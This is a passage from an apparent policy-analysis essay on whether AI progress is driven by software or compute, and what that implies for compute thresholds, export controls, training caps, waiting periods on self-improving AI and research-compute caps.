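The doubling does not show that progress will keep accelerating. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a self-sustaining acceleration continues even when staff and compute are constant, but Anthropic was adding both. A company can double its pace once by giving every researcher good agents and still remain below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

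Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration neglects the compute used for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The rest of the acceleration would disappear from any forecast in which compute stops growing.

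An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only one of two necessary steps. If each step uses half the compute, AI can reduce the total by at most half, even if the step it improves ends up needing no compute.

They also consider it plausible that AI will speed up narrow, checkable work, including optimising algorithms, without an equal gain in economically useful abilities. But revenue from a more capable model pays for more chips and data, so spending could accelerate progress even if the software feedback loop is too weak to do so alone.

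### Two readings of scale dependence

Forethought argues that, if the future resembles the past, scale dependence should lower forecasts of progress at fixed compute. Efficiency would double about every 13 months instead of every eight.

But Forethought also explains why the future might not resemble the past. If each level of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile, researchers working at 10²⁷ FLOP cannot exhaust a set that becomes available only at 10³², and the size of the earlier sets is weak evidence about the size of the next one. A software explosion that began after compute reached 10³² FLOP could then draw on many methods that were useless before.

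Such methods would also be easy to notice in large experiments. Forethought imagines a world that had reached 2026 without the transformer, in which even a badly built transformer would far outperform an LSTM.

Fixed-compute measurements support the lower forecast, at least for pretraining. The argument for the higher forecast depends on methods that nobody has found yet, so it gives more reason to widen a forecast's range than to raise its central estimate. It also suggests that software progress might not slow immediately when compute stops growing, because researchers would have only begun to explore the methods suited to that scale.

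### Data shortages

A lack of data could also break the feedback loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages would slow the process without stopping it.

Forethought does not expect the *quantity* of data to be a serious problem once AI can do AI research. Software progress means achieving the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Two other problems would slow progress:

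- **Quality.** Companies now improve their data by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, which is harder.
- **Coverage.** Models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it. A method that AI has just invented has no such literature. Current models learn inefficiently, so a few AI-written papers would not replace it.

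Forethought argues that data problems would slow each stage by about the same proportion. If successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought thinks data problems are unlikely to make the whole process take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If it doubled at each stage, it would cancel the acceleration, so that advances that would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months would, for example, take 18 months each. Better data may well become steadily harder to create as models move further beyond what people can check.

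A permanent fall in the return to research would also matter more than a one-time delay. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, better data accounted for 66% of the combined gain from data and training recipes. At that share, if data improvements became half as productive above human level, total software progress per unit of effort would fall by a third. This would raise the productivity gain needed per point in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration from 15% to about 23%.

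Forethought's best evidence against a data bottleneck is that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts, and software progress may not have slowed there. Reinforcement learning can also produce better-than-human examples when answers are easy to check. Forethought concedes that missing data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and that scale dependence "could very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion, though it classifies the latter as a shortage of compute.

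Forethought expects a lack of data for the rest of the economy to be a smaller obstacle later, because AI could first invent a method that learns as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. This forecast assumes that the new method would transfer from digital tasks to practical ones. The transformer is some evidence that it would, since it was designed for text but also worked for images and sound.

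### Which input did past forecasters misjudge?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

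| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
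| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey medians with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The larger errors in forecasts for 2026 suggest that forecasters misjudged the rate of progress more than its starting point.

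Some forecasters still underestimated progress after the faster trend was clear. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours that year. By early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, that forecast looked clearly too low.

Todd gives two reasons for the early errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misread how steady progress appears on benchmarks. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%. Correct forecasts of compute and software would not have prevented this second error, because it arose in translating capability into test scores.

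Todd does not divide the remaining error between compute and software, but training compute is unlikely to be the main cause. GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Forecasters probably underestimated software progress, including the gains from reinforcement learning. They may also have underestimated the compute available for running experiments and generating answers, since they underestimated the revenue that helps pay for it.

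A better test would require separate forecasts for compute and software. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web tool that converts any projected path of compute into a path for the time horizon. Forecasters could record their compute path now and later replace it with the actual one. Any error that disappeared would have come from misjudging compute, and the rest from software or from the tool's model. Existing surveys don't allow this. In August 2025, METR asked about the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median answers were 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. Effective compute combines compute and software, so we can't tell from the answers which one the respondents expected to change.

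## What each answer implies for governing AI through computing power

Most rules written specifically for frontier AI refer to computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues give the standard reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Inspectors can detect compute, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and they can count it in chips or operations. Suppliers can withhold it, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A government can't control ideas this way, because anyone can copy them once they're published.

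Large training runs are easier to detect than small ones because they need more chips and power. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts. Over the same period, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 chips, and a run of 10²² FLOP takes about three. Regulating AI through compute therefore works best if dangerous capabilities keep requiring large runs. Whether they do depends on how quickly methods improve and whether the improvements also help small runs.

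### Reporting thresholds

A reporting threshold doesn't forbid anything. It picks out the models whose developers have extra duties.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can argue that a particular model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops.

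California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

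The difference between the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's of 10²⁶ matters in practice. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the European count also includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which could easily push the model over. It would still be far below California's threshold, although DeepSeek judged it to be only three to six months behind the leading American models.

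### Export controls

Export controls withhold chips from particular countries. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since 2023 the main metric has been "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, well above the 4,800 at which exporters need a licence. The policy on granting licences has changed several times. In January 2026, for example, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

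Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. How long a lead this gives the US depends on the source of progress. The table shows how long a follower with equally good methods and a ninth of the leader's training compute would take to reach the leader's present capability.

| Software progress at fixed compute | Follower's compute grows 5-fold a year | Follower's compute grows 2-fold a year |
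|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 7 months | 9 months |
| 3-fold a year | 10 months | 15 months |
| None | 16 months | 38 months |

If methods improve 10-fold a year regardless of the size of training runs, controls that slow the growth of the follower's computing power from 5-fold to 2-fold a year gain the leader only two months. If all improvement in methods depends on larger runs, the same controls gain the leader almost two years.

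DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag is shorter than any figure in the table. The nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries, and American companies divide their share among several competing laboratories and many customers. A follower can also train on a leader's outputs, which chip controls do not prevent.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again supports "holding the line" on the controls, and his company, Anthropic, would benefit from weaker Chinese competition. But Mertens and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their data on published models. They doubt that any company or country can keep its lead without better access to compute.

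### How fast a cap loses force

A cap goes further than a reporting threshold by prohibiting training runs above a certain size. The best-known proposal is a draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs have probably used a hundred times that much.

Better methods gradually undo a cap, because developers learn to get more from the compute they are allowed. The time this takes is:

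t = ln(C/C_cap)/ln g

C is the training compute a capability now requires, C_cap is the cap, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year at the capped scale. If a capability now requires 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, efficiency must improve 100-fold.

| Assumed rate of software progress | Yearly gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's estimate for all training | 10-fold | 2.0 |
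| The 2024 estimate for pretraining | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Forethought's figure for fixed compute | 1.9-fold (doubling every 13 months) | 7.2 |
| Patel and Han's small-scale experiment | 1.6-fold | 10 |

Forethought calculated the third rate from the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The rate applies when compute is fixed, as it would be under a cap, but it was calculated at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed limit. Forethought warns that the rate would be different at other scales, so the 7.2-year figure is an extrapolation. The rate also includes the one-time gain from switching to transformers.

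Nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2, provides a rough check. Steven Byrnes attributes a 40-fold saving over seven years to better learning algorithms and data. At that rate, a 100-fold saving would take almost nine years. Both this result and Patel and Han's experiment concern small models and mostly pretraining, so they leave out the improvements in reinforcement learning that help explain the 10-fold estimate.

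The rates also describe a world without a cap, and progress under one could be faster or slower. Researchers who had to work below 10²⁴ FLOP would have a stronger reason to look for methods that suit small runs. But some of the fastest measured gains came from training small models on the outputs of large ones, and a cap would prevent new large models. Developers could still use the outputs of existing ones unless the agreement restricted that too.

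To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as methods improve. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² after 4.2 years. Three H100s can complete a run of that size in three months, and inspectors would struggle to find it.

### Should a cap also restrict research?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumed a 3-fold annual gain and therefore concluded that the agreement must also prohibit some AI research. The institute concedes in its proposal that such a ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

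Forethought draws two policy conclusions from the evidence that the largest gains depend on scale. First, a firm cap on computing power would stay effective for longer than the proposal assumes, because part of the measured 3-fold gain came from running known methods at larger scales and would stop under a cap. Second, banning or monitoring research would therefore be less necessary.

The second concerns the opposite policy, which lets compute grow while trying to slow algorithmic progress. AI 2040, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would take this approach, letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought expects this to work poorly, because methods whose advantage grows with compute are easy to notice in large experiments.

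The second conclusion seems stronger than the first because it requires only that a few scale-dependent methods remain undiscovered, whereas the first requires most future gains to depend on scale. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive evidence. If reinforcement learning works well in models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a cap at that level could become less effective in a few years.

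A cap might also slow the research itself, since experiments need compute. Barnett's catalogue suggests this effect would have been limited in the past, because even a cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed about half of the listed innovations.

### Wider access and greater capability

A rule can aim to limit how many people have a given AI capability, or to restrain the most advanced developer. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown separate these problems in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). In their terms, more efficient training has an access effect, in which more people can afford a model of a given capability, and a performance effect, in which everyone can train a better model with the same compute.

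Suppose one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and another 10²⁴, and both become 3 times as efficient each year. After 4.2 years, the smaller developer can match what the larger one can do today. But by then the larger one is also 100 times as efficient, so it still has 100 times as much effective compute. If new methods help large runs more than small ones, its lead grows.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments can therefore watch a few companies for early warning, and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. The usefulness of this delay depends on the danger. If a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, the threat grows as more people gain access, even if the leading companies have far better models. In cybersecurity, a defender with a much stronger model may be able to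 offset the spread of weaker ones.

The access effect also applies to using models that others have trained, where it has been very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

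The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A government preparing for a newly dangerous capability therefore has the least time just after the capability first appears.

This estimate should not replace g in the calculation for a cap, because it measures the price of running models, which also depends on hardware, competition and how much money companies are willing to lose. It also tracks the cheapest way to reach a score, and typical buyers may save much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026. Prices per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The 13-fold figure is probably more relevant for a buyer who wants one specific capability and can shop around.

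A training cap or reporting threshold does not stop this kind of diffusion once a model is on sale or its parameters are public, but safeguards on the model and restrictions on who may use it can.

### Hooker's critique of thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict particular abilities, and the laws gave no scientific reason for choosing either number. Some small models also outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. Hooker recommended thresholds that move with the models being released, and a risk index that includes measures besides compute.

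One of Hooker's examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with 22 times as many parameters. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so Falcon used only about five times as much as Llama. The example therefore partly shows that parameter count, rather than compute, is a poor measure of capability. Still, a fivefold reduction in compute within a year is enough to take a model from well above a compute threshold to well below it.

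A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Training compute at the frontier keeps growing, so a threshold that once caught one or two exceptional models soon catches many ordinary ones. Raising the threshold along with the frontier would solve this problem, but it would exempt models whose capabilities are still dangerous after the frontier has moved past them.

Training after pretraining makes compute thresholds even less reliable. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training improved OpenAI's models as much as using about 10 times the training compute would have, while adding less than 20% to the compute used. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay just under California's threshold after such training, but on some tests it might perform like a model trained with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

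Neither California's count nor the European one includes the compute used to answer questions. By the estimate that Ord cites, using 1,000 times as much compute per answer has the same effect as using 100 times as much for training. If that ratio held over the whole range, a model trained under the 10²⁴ cap could already match one trained with 10²⁶. Under Chinchilla's rule, the larger model would have about 10 times as many parameters, so each answer from the smaller model would take about 100 times as much compute as one from the larger. That would discourage mass use, but it might not deter someone who wanted to use the model for a single attack.

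In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet, and the calculation costs almost nothing. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should then rely on tests of the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. Heavy use of compute to run trained models is also visible, because serving many people or running many agents takes a large data centre.

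The filter argument is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models, because the only added requirement for those models is passing some tests. It is a weaker answer to the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models, because models below the threshold don't get tested. The European Commission's power to designate such models helps only if someone notices them first.

### Measures aimed at research and capability

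A government could also regulate what companies do with their models and their research compute. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the suggested wait as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which an agency would have the power to extend.

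The measure targets the feedback loop between better models and faster research. Research continues during the wait with the previous model, so each wait delays the next model by less than its own length. Suppose that each generation takes six months of work at the original pace, and that every new model doubles the pace:

1. The first generation takes 6 months, with or without the rule.
2. Without a wait, the second takes 3 months at double speed. With a two-month wait, the company does two months' worth of work at the old speed and the other four months' worth in two months, so it takes 4.
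3. The third takes 1.5 months without a wait and 2.5 with one.

The two-month wait sets research back by one month per generation, and the delays add up. If a new model sped up research by only 10%, the same wait would set it back by about five days per generation.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model by the AI Futures Project to make a more detailed calculation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland, who works on that project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These results agree largely because they come from the same model, which assumes that AI assistance greatly speeds up further progress.

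Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Lifland expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. One would expect such a short delay if software drives progress, and a group that gave more weight to training compute would presumably estimate a longer one.

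The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), called 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland sees more value in it as practice, but wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

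#### Capping research compute

The AI Futures Project prefers a limit on the share of compute that a company uses for research to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this research. Under a cap, the company would move most of that compute to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

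How much the cap would slow research depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. The table applies their production function, with equal weights, to a fall in research compute from 64% to 15% of a fixed total, with research labour unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 23% |
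| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2.58 | 57% |

Even the most favourable case for researchers leaves only a little over half of the original effort, so the cap's effect depends less on the dispute than one might expect. The real loss would probably be larger, because AI agents use the same chips and the cap would also reduce research labour. But if a company's total compute kept growing, a fixed percentage would allow more research every year. If total compute tripled every year, the company would regain its original research compute after about 16 months.

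elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on research compute as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

Both measures require someone to check how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Even a waiting period needs such checks, because a company could run the forbidden model on chips that nobody monitors. Rules about research therefore still depend on being able to detect and count compute.

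Classifying the work is harder than counting the chips. The same training run may improve a product and give researchers information about the next model, and a company under a cap has a strong incentive to describe research as customer service or safety work.

Capability tests avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Amodei would let the government block the release, internal use or further training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. Tests also can't be run until a model exists, and by then other people may be able to steal it or its developers may already be using it.

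### What evidence would favour each measure

Slow progress at fixed compute would be the best evidence in favor of a cap on training compute. A funder could test for this by limiting several good teams to 10²⁴ FLOP per training run and measuring how much their models improved over two or three years. The test would have to include post-training, and the teams would have to report separately how much they gained from using larger models as teachers. A run at the limit costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, though the experiments behind it could cost several times as much. If the teams became 10 times as efficient every year, a cap at that level would be of little use without restrictions on research.

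Changes in the rules would provide the most useful evidence on whether export controls work. Tightening or loosening the rules changes how much compute Chinese companies can buy but doesn't directly change their methods, so it is one of the events Whitfill recommended looking for. Controls would look effective if the companies' lag grew after the rules tightened and shrank after they loosened. The result would need careful interpretation because companies stockpile and smuggle chips, and the lag may take a year or more to respond.

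Regulators could check a reporting threshold by testing a sample of models below it for dangerous capabilities. If a few of the models had them, that would be a reason to lower the threshold or add other criteria. If many did, that would favour testing models directly, provided the tests proved hard to cheat and their results matched how the models later behaved in use.

A waiting period is most useful if the newest model greatly speeds up research. METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI assistance. Anthropic could help settle this by extending its 14-day experiment for some randomly chosen teams and comparing their progress with that of teams using the new model. A small difference would favour limits on research compute instead, especially if teams with fewer chips fell well behind.
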